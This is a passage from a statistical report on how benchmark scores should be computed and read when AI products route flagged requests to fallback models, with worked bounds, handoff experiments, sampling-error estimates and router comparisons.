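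The blended score is the most sensible headline for a general leaderboard, with the failure score beside it, as Vals AI reported for Fable 5.1. The leaderboard should also give the number of fallback runs so that readers can calculate the third score. An evaluator who drops runs instead should rescore the competing models on the same remaining tasks, as *Agents' Last Exam* apparently did.

### When the classifier changes between two tests

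*Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that any score taken with the classifiers on can go out of date when Anthropic adjusts them. Anthropic adjusted them soon after the June tests, when it withdrew Fable 5 and then released it again in July with added safeguards.

Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, ran its benchmarks on both releases. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026), and the July release scored 54.8% (Mercor, *Fable 5 is back*). The July release still ranked first, but its lead over Opus 4.8 had roughly halved, to 9.5 points.

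Almost all of the loss came from the "Observability" half of the benchmark, in which the model debugs software using records of how the software behaved. Fable 5's score on those tasks fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on the "Integration" tasks fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. Its score on APEX-Agents, which covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, was 43.6% in June and 43.3% in July.

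A general decline in the model would probably have lowered the other scores too. The pattern fits a classifier that had started to flag debugging, which can look like a search for security holes. Mercor attributed the lost points to the safeguards, but also wrote that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis, as opposed to construction". That second description could mislead readers, because it presents a possible effect of the classifier as a weakness in the model's reasoning. Counting the Observability runs with a refusal or fallback in each month would help distinguish between these explanations.

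BridgeBench also reran Fable 5 in July, and reportedly only 3 of the 12 debugging tasks reached the model. If that is right, the debugging score mostly measured the classifier. Counting the blocked tasks as failures would cap the score at 25%, however good Fable 5 was. Dropping them would leave three tasks, so each one would change the score by 33 percentage points. The 3-of-12 figure is second-hand, and BridgeBench's earlier comparison of six tasks with 30 is another reason for caution. Mercor's tests are better evidence of the same effect because they include the APEX-Agents result, where almost nothing changed.

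### How leaderboards list the newer models

At first, some leaderboards put the fallback in the model's name and others didn't. On June 11, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed the leader of an Artificial Analysis benchmark as "Claude Fable 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Opus 4.8 Fallback)". The same issue listed several results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, under just "Claude Fable 5". The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that the *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard listed the 22.0% composite score under "Claude Code (claude-fable-5)", without naming Opus 4.8.

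By September, Artificial Analysis was reporting fallback as a share of output tokens rather than tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index, with the fallback models producing about 4% of output tokens. Because the 8% reported for Fable 5 was a share of tasks, the two figures don't show that fallbacks halved. A fallback that answers a short science question affects a whole task but uses very few tokens, while one that takes over a long programming session uses many. The share of tasks is more useful for scoring because it limits how far the other rules could change the result.

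The index had also changed. It went from ten benchmarks to nine between June and July, and Fable 5's score was 64.9 in June, 60 in July and 62 in September. Comparing Fable 5.1's 66 with Fable 5's June score gives a gain of about one point, but Artificial Analysis measured a gain of four points with both models on the same version of the index.

Even two blended scores on the same benchmark can differ. Artificial Analysis reported 91.4% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Vals AI reported 85.02%. This 6.4-point gap is slightly larger than the one between the results of Vals AI's own two scoring rules. Different harnesses or different numbers of fallbacks could explain the gap, and chance could explain part of it.

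The label has since disappeared from several tables. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench*, a test of building web applications, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first in November 2026 with 93.77%. Its columns cover the harness, cost, tokens and time, but not fallbacks. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 by name alone, next to models from OpenAI and Google. Fallbacks may have been rare in these tests, since web applications and abstract puzzles have little to do with biology or cyberattacks, but the tables don't show whether they were.

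The omission is more worrying where a benchmark's subject does overlap with a classifier's. Snorkel AI helps fund *Agents' Last Exam*, and its leaderboard for the benchmark lists the model, reasoning effort and harness, but not fallbacks. Yet Claude Code falls back from Fable models to Opus by default.

On September 4, Vals AI reported that Fable 5.1 had taken first place on its RSI Index, a set of five tasks in which a model does AI research on its own. Fable 5.1 scored 35.03%, and the previous leader, Opus 5, scored 32.10%. AI-development requests flagged by a classifier now go to Opus 5, but the announcement did not include the number of fallbacks during those tasks. If there were any, Fable 5.1's score includes work by Opus 5.

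## Estimating the named model's own performance

A blended score and the share of runs that used a fallback together limit what the named model could have scored by itself, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic published both figures for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, along with scores for two related models. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its runs a safeguard blocked a request and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but ran without the added safeguards, scored 88.0%.

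Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 all ran at high reasoning effort in the same harness. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, for 445 runs per model. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs for Fable 5, but 375 passes and 93 fallbacks out of 445 would match the percentages it reports. It also doesn't say how many of the fallback runs passed.

### Bounds from Fable 5's figures alone

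The economist Charles Manski is known for a cautious way of handling missing data. The researcher fills in the missing results with the worst possible values, then with the best, and reports the range between the two answers rather than a single guess.

Fable 5 passed between 80.2% and 100% of the runs that Opus 4.8 did not take over, which made up 79.1% of the total. The low end assumes that Opus 4.8 passed every run it took over. Those runs would supply 20.9 of the 84.3 points, leaving 63.4 for Fable 5, and 63.4 / 79.1 is 80.2%. The high end assumes that Fable 5 passed all of its own runs, which would supply 79.1 points, and that Opus 4.8 passed only about a quarter of the runs it took over. With fallbacks counted as failures, Fable 5's score was between 63.4% and 79.1%.

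The same calculation works for any benchmark. If P is the blended score and f the share of runs with a fallback, the named model's own passes, as a share of all runs, lie between

max(0, P − f) and min(P, 1 − f).

Dividing both ends by 1 − f gives the range for the pass rate on untouched runs. When most runs pass, as here, the first range is only as wide as the failure rate, 15.7%, because the uncertainty is about which model failed those runs.

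A capability researcher would want to know what Fable 5 would have scored if it had finished every run itself. The bounds on that score are much wider, from 63.4% to 100%, because Fable 5 might have failed all the runs that Opus took over or passed them all.

### Compliers and principal strata

A narrower answer needs more data or more assumptions. Statisticians have worked out which assumptions help, mostly for trials in which some patients don't take the treatment they are offered.

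In an invented trial, researchers offer a drug to 1,000 patients and withhold it from another 1,000, who can't get it elsewhere. Of the patients offered the drug, 60% take it. Half of everyone in the first group recovers, compared with 38% of the second. Comparing only the 600 who took the drug with the whole second group would be unfair, because people who take their medicine may be healthier to begin with.

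Statisticians call patients who would take the drug if offered it "compliers". Random assignment puts about the same share of compliers in both groups, although nobody can identify them in the second. If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, the whole 12-point difference must come from the 60% who are compliers. The drug therefore raises their recovery rate by 12 / 0.6, or 20 points, which is called the complier average causal effect.

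*Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1993; journal version 1996) sets out the conditions for this calculation. The offer must affect recovery only through the drug (the "exclusion restriction"), and there must be no "defiers", people who would take the drug only if nobody offered it. Imbens and Angrist (1994) call the result a "local average treatment effect" because it describes only the people whose treatment changes with the offer.

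In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin extended the idea into principal stratification, which sorts patients into principal strata, such as compliers. Since the treatment a patient gets can't change their stratum, comparing treatments within a stratum is fair. But *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* points out that researchers can never observe how a patient behaves under both treatments, so the groups they see are usually mixtures of strata. In a trial of telecare for older people discussed in *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, the survivors who had telecare include some people whom it saved and others who would have survived anyway.

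Critics consider many principal strata too hypothetical to guide decisions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that these strata describe an unknown subset of people and rest on assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. In a panel discussion published as *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the biostatistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen also complained that nobody knows who these people are. But he considered compliers less of a problem when the comparison group has no access to the treatment.

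An evaluator who can turn the safeguards off is in that position, because no run in the comparison group can have a fallback. The evaluator can also run each task with the safeguards on and off. In the hardest medical case, the patient has died and, as *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains, has no quality of life to measure. The evaluator's problem is easier because a model that a classifier interrupted could have finished the task.

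### Adding Mythos 5's score

For Terminal-Bench, turning the classifiers on corresponds to offering the drug, and a handoff to Opus 4.8 corresponds to taking it. Mythos 5 is the group without access. Both models attempted the same tasks, which replaces random assignment. Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower, and only the 20.9% of runs with a handoff can explain that, so the average effect of a handoff on those runs was

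(84.3 − 88.0) / 0.209 = −17.7 percentage points.

Opus 4.8's pass rate on these runs was therefore about 18 points lower than the unrestricted model's would have been. This estimate doesn't require the tasks the classifiers pick to be typical, but it does assume that the classifiers don't affect the other runs. If the checks slowed every response and made some of those other runs time out, the calculation would wrongly attribute those failures to the handoffs.

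Two other benchmarks give some support to that assumption. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they scored 80.3% and 80%. The classifiers made little difference to either score, which is what we would expect if they rarely fired and had no side effects.

Mythos 5's score also narrows the bounds. The unrestricted model can't pass more than 100% of the flagged runs, so Opus can't have passed more than 82.3% of them.

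| Quantity | From Fable 5's figures alone | With Mythos 5's score added |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on untouched runs | 80.2–100% | 84.8–100% |
| Score with fallback runs counted as failures | 63.4–79.1% | 67.1–79.1% |
| Pass rate on runs that Opus 4.8 took over | 24.9–100% | 24.9–82.3% |
| Score if the named model had finished every run | 63.4–100% | 88.0% |

All these ranges treat the published scores as exact, so they leave out sampling error.

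### Why Fable 5 scored less than a simple mixture

Someone who knew only the two models' scores and the fallback share might predict Fable 5's result by averaging:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%.

The actual score was 2.6 points lower than predicted. The prediction assumes that the flagged tasks are typical and that Opus does as well when it takes over halfway as when it starts from the beginning. Either assumption could be wrong, or the difference could be due to chance.

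Opus 4.8 scored 5.3 points below Mythos 5 on the whole benchmark. If the flagged tasks were typical, the change of model would account for 5.3 of the 17.7 points lost on those runs, and the interruption for the other 12.4. Opus would then do much worse when continuing Fable 5's unfinished work than when starting from scratch.

An experiment on handoffs makes that unlikely. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, stopped coding agents partway through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and had another model continue. They tried seven switch points, the latest at the median length of the first model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty. When a stronger model handed its full history to a weaker one, the result fell between the scores of the two models working alone:

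| Stronger model, then weaker model | Weaker model alone | After the handoff | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

The weaker models benefited from the work they inherited. If the same is true of Opus 4.8, it must be more than 17.7 points behind Mythos 5 on the flagged tasks. That is possible, since a gap of exactly 17.7 points on those runs would account for 3.7 of the overall 5.3 points, leaving a gap of about 2 points on everything else. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, so the gap is probably wide on tasks that trigger the cyber classifier.

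Ganz and colleagues chose the switch points by counting steps, whereas in a safety fallback a classifier reacts to what the model is doing and may interrupt it at a delicate moment. The result also depends on what the second model receives. Haiku's score after the handoff fell from 65.6% to 60.9% when it got only the edited files, without the history. Weaker models may also take longer, which could turn some passes into failures on a benchmark with a time limit. The runs that Haiku finished took 58 steps on average, compared with 35 for Opus 4.7 alone.

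Some routers hand off in the other direction, from a cheap model to a stronger one when the cheap one struggles. Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% alone but only 69.2% when it continued Haiku's work with the full history. It scored 72.4% when given only the edited files, so Haiku's history seems to have lowered its score. A test of such a router would understate the stronger model's ability.

These results also depend on when the task becomes clear. In a separate test, the user revealed the requirements gradually. When the strong Claude model took over from the weak one, it recovered 86% of its advantage. When a weak model took over from a strong one, it kept only 31% of that advantage, because the last requirements arrived after the switch. Terminal-Bench gives its instructions at the start, so the SWE-bench results are a better guide to it than this test.

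### Sampling error with 89 tasks

The 2.6-point shortfall may not need any explanation besides chance. If all 445 runs were independent, the standard error of Fable 5's score would be

√(0.843 × 0.157 / 445) = 1.7 percentage points.

The predicted 86.9% is calculated from two measured scores, so it has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The shortfall has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large almost a quarter of the time. The estimated loss of 17.7 points on flagged runs is even less certain, with a standard error of about 11 points.

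The runs are not independent, though, because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The effect on the error depends on the question. For a claim about command-line tasks in general, the evaluator has sampled only 89 tasks, and repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error of Fable 5's score rises from 1.7 to 3.0 points. If every attempt at a task gave the same result, it would be 3.9 points.

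For a comparison of models on these particular 89 tasks, the correlation instead reduces the standard error. Every model faced the same tasks, so the choice of tasks adds no error to the difference between their scores. Only the variation between repeated attempts matters, and with ρ at 0.5 the standard error of the shortfall falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points. The shortfall is then 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but still weak evidence.

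A rerun of another model also shows that a gap of this size can easily arise. Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, got 81% for GPT-5.5 in the harness Anthropic used. Anthropic got 83% when it ran the same configuration.

Anthropic's September models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, provide a second comparison. Anthropic reports that on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% over 660 runs and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 990. It gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points, which match the formula for independent runs. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks and similar numbers of runs, it gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points and explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. On that test, models solve two-thirds of the tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. The smaller errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably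 leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Even so, the 5.1-point gap is about two standard errors, and it points the same way as the 3.7-point gap in June. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, although it could still explain the shortfall from the mixture. The developer paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an Anthropic footnote attributed the 5.1 points to cyber safeguards, and objects that the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't give a fallback share, so readers can't calculate the bounds for Fable 5.1. If the measured gap is right, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of the runs, because each affected run can remove at most one pass.

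### Untouched runs are a selected sample

Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0% overall on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Given that overall score, a higher pass rate on Fable 5's untouched runs implies a lower pass rate for the same weights on the flagged runs. If Fable 5 passed every untouched run, those weights would pass only about 43% of the flagged runs, so a perfect score on the untouched runs would not show that the model could do almost anything in the benchmark.

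The handoff experiment shows how task selection can change a model's score. Ganz and colleagues compared models only on tasks that had lasted long enough for a switch to happen. Haiku 4.5, working alone, scored 60.7% on the tasks where its own runs had lasted that long and 54.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.7's had. The model and its answers were the same, so the difference came only from the choice of tasks.

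Safety classifiers filter out tasks by topic. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological research, ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times on its benchmarks. The model almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology, such as how viruses escape immunity, and never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. A high score on the tasks it completed would therefore be evidence about zebrafish genetics but not about viruses. On TxBench-PP, a therapeutics benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if all seven answers were right, it could have scored anywhere from 7% to 100% had it answered every task.

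An evaluator can't fully correct for this by sorting the tasks by topic in advance. On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that the question itself triggered the classifier. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these runs, it had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in single cells. The trigger may therefore be something in the data, which the evaluator wouldn't see in the question.

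When the classifier can trigger a refusal partway through a run, the model's own behaviour affects which runs stay untouched. A careless run that guesses an answer without opening the data may avoid the classifier, while a careful run on the same task sets it off. The untouched runs would then make the model look worse than it is. They could also make it look better, if easy tasks finish before the classifier has anything to react to. The pass rate alone doesn't show which way the bias goes.

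The harness also affects the selection. On SpatialBench-Verified, another of LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. With Opus 5, Claude Code had produced more refusals than Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. So two evaluators who both report "untouched runs" may have scored quite different tasks.

LatchBio found examples of better reasoning by Fable 5.1. In one, the task was to count an individual's structural variants (large changes in DNA) in data that also contained many smaller changes. Fable 5.1 excluded changes shorter than 50 base pairs, and Opus 5 did not. But the company said the overall improvement was hard to measure because Fable 5.1 had attempted fewer tasks and they differed in difficulty.

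### Designs that separate the models

The most direct solution is for the developer to run the same tasks with the safeguards off, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This measures what the weights can do if the reasoning effort, system prompt, harness and time limits stay the same. Some outside evaluators may be able to do this too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are again the same underlying model, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

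The evaluator still has to check which safeguards are off. In one of its behaviour tests, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with every classifier and fallback on. It ran Mythos 5.1 with fallback and the cyber classifiers off, but the other classifiers were on and could still block a run. Anthropic concluded that fallback made behaviour slightly worse on several measures. The comparison can't isolate the effect of fallback, because the cyber classifiers also differed. A third version, with every classifier on and fallback off, would help separate the two effects.

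Running the fallback model alone on the same tasks separates the effect of using a weaker model from the effect of the interruption. Suppose a classifier stops all five of Fable 5's runs on one task, and Opus 4.8 takes over and passes two of them. If Opus passes three out of five when it starts from scratch, and Mythos 5 passes all five, then the weaker model accounts for two of the lost passes and the interruption for one. Five attempts are far too few to trust for a single task, but the evaluator can add up the differences across all the flagged tasks, weighting each task by its number of fallback runs. This assumes that Opus has the same settings when it starts as when it takes over, and that the runs the classifier stopped were no harder than other attempts at the same task.

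Anthropic already has the runs it needs to do this for Terminal-Bench 2.1. If it published a table showing each model's passes and the number of Fable 5 runs that fell back on each of the 89 tasks, readers could test the competing explanations. They could also calculate the sampling error properly by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together, as Ganz and colleagues did for their comparisons.

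An evaluator without special access can compare competitors by scoring every model on the tasks that none of them handed over. The comparison is fair but covers only those tasks. The shared set can also become small. When three products each hand over 20% of tasks, it contains 80% of the benchmark if they hand over the same tasks, but only about half if their choices are unrelated. In the handoff experiment, the shared set of hard tasks had only about 25 tasks per comparison, so Ganz and colleagues treated those results as exploratory.

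It is better to choose the shared tasks with one batch of runs and score the models on a new batch. If the same runs serve both purposes, a task may be in the set only because the named model happened to solve it before the classifier fired. A few fallbacks will still occur in the second batch, so the evaluator needs a scoring rule for them.

Repeated runs show how often a classifier flags each task. If it flags 20% of attempts at a task, there is about a one-in-three chance that five attempts will all go unflagged, so five attempts can't show that the task is safe from fallback. With 20 attempts, that chance falls to about 1%. When a classifier flags a task only some of the time, the unflagged runs also give the evaluator a little direct evidence of the named model's ability on that task. Treating those runs as typical assumes that the classifier fires independently of how well the model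 is doing. When a classifier stops every attempt at a task, more attempts add no information about the named model, and the evaluator can measure its performance only by running it with the safeguards off.

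## Carrying a benchmark score over to real use

Even with good estimates of how each model performs on a benchmark, a buyer still has to work out how the product will perform on their own requests. A routed product's score is a weighted average:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Here w is the share of requests that a model receives, and a is its accuracy on those requests. Both depend on what people ask. Suppose a router chooses between a strong model that is right 90% of the time and a weak one that is right 60%. It sends the strong model 80% of a benchmark's questions but only 30% of users' requests, because most of the users' requests look easy.

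Benchmark: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%

Real use: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%

The score differs by 15 points even though the models and the router are the same. With two models, the difference is the change in the share of requests each one handles multiplied by the gap in their accuracy, here 0.5 × 30. A large change in traffic therefore has little effect on the score if both models are about equally accurate on those requests.

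### When accuracy changes too

The example assumes that each model is as accurate on users' requests as on the benchmark. But the everyday requests that reach the weak model are probably easier than the benchmark questions it received. If the weak model gets 95% of those requests right, the product scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 95 = 93.5% in use, which is higher than its benchmark score. A reader who knows only the shares therefore can't tell whether the benchmark score overstates or understates the product's accuracy in use.

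On SRE Bench, 74% of Fable 5.1's runs had a fallback. The pass rate was 41.8% without a fallback and 16.4% with one, for an overall score of 22.9%. If only 5% of runs had a fallback and both pass rates stayed the same, the score would be 40.5%. On *Agents' Last Exam*, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 pass rates of 22.8% without a fallback and 17.6% with one, so lowering the fallback rate to 5% would raise its score only from 22.0% to 22.5%.

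The 40.5% would still mislead an engineer who keeps online services running, because that engineer's requests resemble the benchmark's and would probably trigger the classifier about as often. The relevant share is the share of the reader's own requests that trigger the classifier, which may be far from the average across all customers.

### Fallback rates and what they count

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), put the average fallback rate in ordinary use at under 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis measured higher rates on its knowledge tests but a lower one on GDPval-AA, a set of professional work tasks.

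| Model | Where | Fallback rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Ordinary use | Under 5% | Sessions |
| Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | About 8% | Tasks |
| Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | Questions |
| Fable 5 | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 9% | Questions |
| Fable 5 | GDPval-AA | 2% | Tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Intelligence Index | About 4% | Output tokens |

The rates for tasks and questions are roughly comparable, and they differ mostly because of subject matter. For a company that wants Fable 5 for office work, the 2% rate is more relevant than the 8% average.

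Rates per session are harder to compare with rates per task because longer sessions and tasks have more chances to trigger a classifier. If a classifier flagged 0.25% of requests, independently of one another, it would flag 0.25% of single-question tasks, 4.9% of sessions with 20 requests and 22% of agent runs with 100 requests. The figures of under 5% of sessions and 20.9% of Terminal-Bench runs could therefore be consistent even if requests from ordinary users and from the benchmark triggered the classifier equally often. Anthropic's announcement doesn't define a session or give a typical length.

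The fallback model's share of the work also depends on what happens after the switch. Suppose that in five of 100 ten-request conversations, a classifier flags the third request, and Opus answers that request and the seven that follow. The fallback rate is 5% of sessions but 4% of requests. If Opus's answers are half as long as Fable's, it is about 2% of output tokens. If all five users switch back to Fable right after the flagged request, and nothing triggers the classifier again, the rate is still 5% of sessions but only 0.5% of requests. The rate used in the mixture formula should be a share of the units the benchmark scores, which are usually tasks.

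Announcements of improved safeguards need the same care. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 85% applies to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both could be true if most people who ask Fable about biology ask simple questions. A benchmark of research biology might see almost no reduction, because Anthropic still sends that work to Opus. In the second announcement, Anthropic also promises around 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session, but only from the cybersecurity safeguards.

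### Four routers on four benchmarks

Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, measured how the shares change with the benchmark. They compared four open-source routers on 290 tasks from four benchmarks, with a cheap, a middle and a strong model to choose from. For three benchmarks, they ran GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 three times on every task. For the fourth, RouterBench, they used results its developers had already logged. They then recorded which model each router picked and looked up that model's result, using the same set of answers for every router.

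Of the four, only vLLM Semantic Router varied its choice of model much. The table compares its scores with those the mixture formula predicts from each model's accuracy on all of a benchmark's tasks. A router that assigned tasks at random in the same proportions would get the predicted score on average.

| Benchmark | Cheap / middle / strong | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench (questions) | 82% / 2% / 17% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
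| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 70% / 8% / 22% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 36% / 44% / 20% | 71.1% | 73.0% |
| WebArena (using websites) | 66% / 34% / 0% | 14.7% | 15.0% |

The cheap model's share ranged from 36% to 82% with the same settings throughout. The router's choice of tasks made no statistically significant difference on any benchmark, although the samples were small. Kumar and Saminathan could rule out an effect as large as five points only on WebArena, and they couldn't rule out one of three points there.

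The prediction was furthest off on BFCL. The strong model passed 80.0% of runs across all 30 tasks, but only 57.1% on the seven tasks the router sent it. Seven tasks are too few to show that the router chose badly, but the gap is the same kind of selection effect that distorts scores on untouched runs.

Each of the other three routers sent all or nearly all requests to a single model. LiteLLM Router and RouteLLM always picked the cheap model. Aurelio Semantic Router picked the middle model every time on three benchmarks and 97% of the time on the fourth, mainly because the requests seldom matched its example phrases and it fell back on a default. Kumar and Saminathan had supplied those phrases and that default, and they had not tuned RouteLLM's threshold for these models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the routers could work with better settings.

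Aurelio did best of the four on three benchmarks, but the scores alone don't show that it routed skilfully. Always choosing the middle model gave the same score on three benchmarks and came within 0.3 points on the other. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison covering 21 datasets and 33 models, also found that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

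Kumar and Saminathan also found that when part of its software was unreachable, their vLLM deployment accepted the routing configuration but returned a single default tier instead of routing the requests. They discovered this fault by checking the record of each decision, and fixed it before producing the final numbers. The scores alone might not have revealed it, because three other routers chose a single model nearly every time without any fault. If a company's router failed this way after launch, the company would be running one model, while its benchmark score came from a mixture of models.

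### Grading errors

The formula also needs accurate grades for each model. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, put 51,689 questions and instructions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, which gave 206,756 pairs of a query and a model. A language model graded all the answers. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, Garg and Sagtani also compared the chosen letter with the official answer. They measured what routing could gain as the difference between the largest and smallest models:

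| Benchmark | Gain according to the grading model | Gain according to the official answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

On MMLU, the grader often withheld full marks from answers with the correct letter, more often for the largest model than for the smallest. On MedQA, it gave the larger models full marks for some confident, well-organised answers that ended in the wrong letter. Garg and Sagtani conclude in their abstract that existing estimates of routing's benefits are "substantially inflated", but their MMLU result suggests the opposite.

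These errors carry over when a reader adjusts the shares. If a provider moved half of all MMLU-like requests from the smallest model to the largest, and those requests were typical, the predicted gain would be 8 points using the grader's figures and more than 14 using the official answers.

The official answers aren't a perfect standard either. Garg and Sagtani's length limit cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU. They then excluded answers with no readable letter, which made up 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest's. Counting those as wrong would raise the MMLU gain from 28.9 to about 31 points.

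### Reweighting a published score

A score is more useful when the evaluator breaks it down by type of request. For each type, the report should give the number of tasks, the share each model answered, and each model's accuracy on the tasks it answered. Readers can then reweight the results to match their own mix of requests.

Aurelio scored 68.3% on RouterBench, 81.1% on BFCL, 81.3% on tau2-bench and 22.0% on WebArena. The equally weighted average is 63.2%. A company that mostly wants an agent to use websites might put 70% of the weight on WebArena and 10% on each of the others, which gives 38.5%. Kumar and Saminathan report 38.5% for a mix of 75% WebArena and 25% tau2-bench, but that mix gives 36.8%. The 70/10/10/10 mix reproduces their figures for all four routers, so they probably printed the wrong weights. Readers can spot and correct the mistake because the paper reports each benchmark's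 score separately.

Reweighting can also change which router looks best. LiteLLM beat Aurelio by 2.2 points on BFCL, a difference that could easily be chance, and lost by 38.3 points on RouterBench. In a mix of those two kinds of requests, LiteLLM would score higher overall only if at least about 95% resembled BFCL's.

If the routing rule stays the same, this calculation needs only the product's overall score for each type. The breakdown by model helps readers judge what might happen if the shares changed, but only if the evaluator applies one scoring rule throughout. The scoring rule varies in Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 got zero for tasks where a safeguard intervened, whereas an Opus model finished such tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the rise from 17.1% to 31.4% may therefore come from the change of rule, but the table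 doesn't include the fallback shares needed to work out how much.

### Testing on real requests

Testing with a sample of the buyer's own requests avoids much of this guesswork. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) describes a free tool for testing a router that chooses among 28 models. The tool sends the developer's prompts to both the router and a single model for comparison. It records which model handled each prompt and reports how the prompts were distributed among the models, along with quality, cost and response time. A language model grades each pair of answers in both orders so that neither answer benefits from coming first. Swapping the order doesn't address the errors that Garg and Sagtani found, so the developer should check some grades against known answers.

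Microsoft's example command samples 100 prompts. If 5% of requests go to one of the models, the sample will contain only about five of its answers. The sample can still give a rough overall score, because that model contributes so little to it, but five answers are too few to measure the model's own accuracy. Even 1,000 prompts would yield only about 50 answers, and the standard error for that model's accuracy could be as high as 7 percentage points. A developer who cares about a rare route can collect extra requests of the kind that trigger it, then weight them by their usual share of traffic when calculating the overall score.

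For products with safety fallbacks, the sample should consist of whole conversations, with any memory and files the classifiers would read. According to Anthropic, if a user switches back to Fable after a fallback, the flagged request may still be in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Isolated prompts would probably understate the fallback rate.

### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the routing rule in real use is the one the evaluator tested. When Kumar and Saminathan lowered RouteLLM's threshold from 0.30 to 0.20, all 60 RouterBench tasks moved from the cheap model to the strong one, and the score rose from 30% to 80%. Nobody could have predicted the second score by reweighting the first result, because the strong model had answered none of the tasks in the first run.

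The same problem arises when a provider retunes a classifier. A company that relied on Mercor's June debugging score for Fable 5 would have been wrong by 19 points after the July release. Anthropic's August biology update moved requests in the other direction, from Opus to Fable 5. Older results would show how well Opus had handled those questions, but not how well Fable 5 would.

No choice of weights can make up for a type of request that the benchmark leaves out. Garg and Sagtani trained routers on general instructions, and the routers picked the right model for 78.7% of similar instructions but only 39.2% of medical questions. They had learned to choose the smallest model almost every time and kept doing so, but that model was good enough for far fewer of the medical questions. The loss was much smaller in *LLM Router* (2026), where six routers trained only on science and technology questions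 were tested on the humanities and social sciences. The final answers were 0.4 to 5.7 points less accurate than with routers trained on a full mix of subjects.

Quotas, server load and earlier flags on an account can also affect routing, so the evaluator has to measure the shares on the kinds of account and at the times of day that matter to the buyer.

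## Reporting the configuration and its deviations

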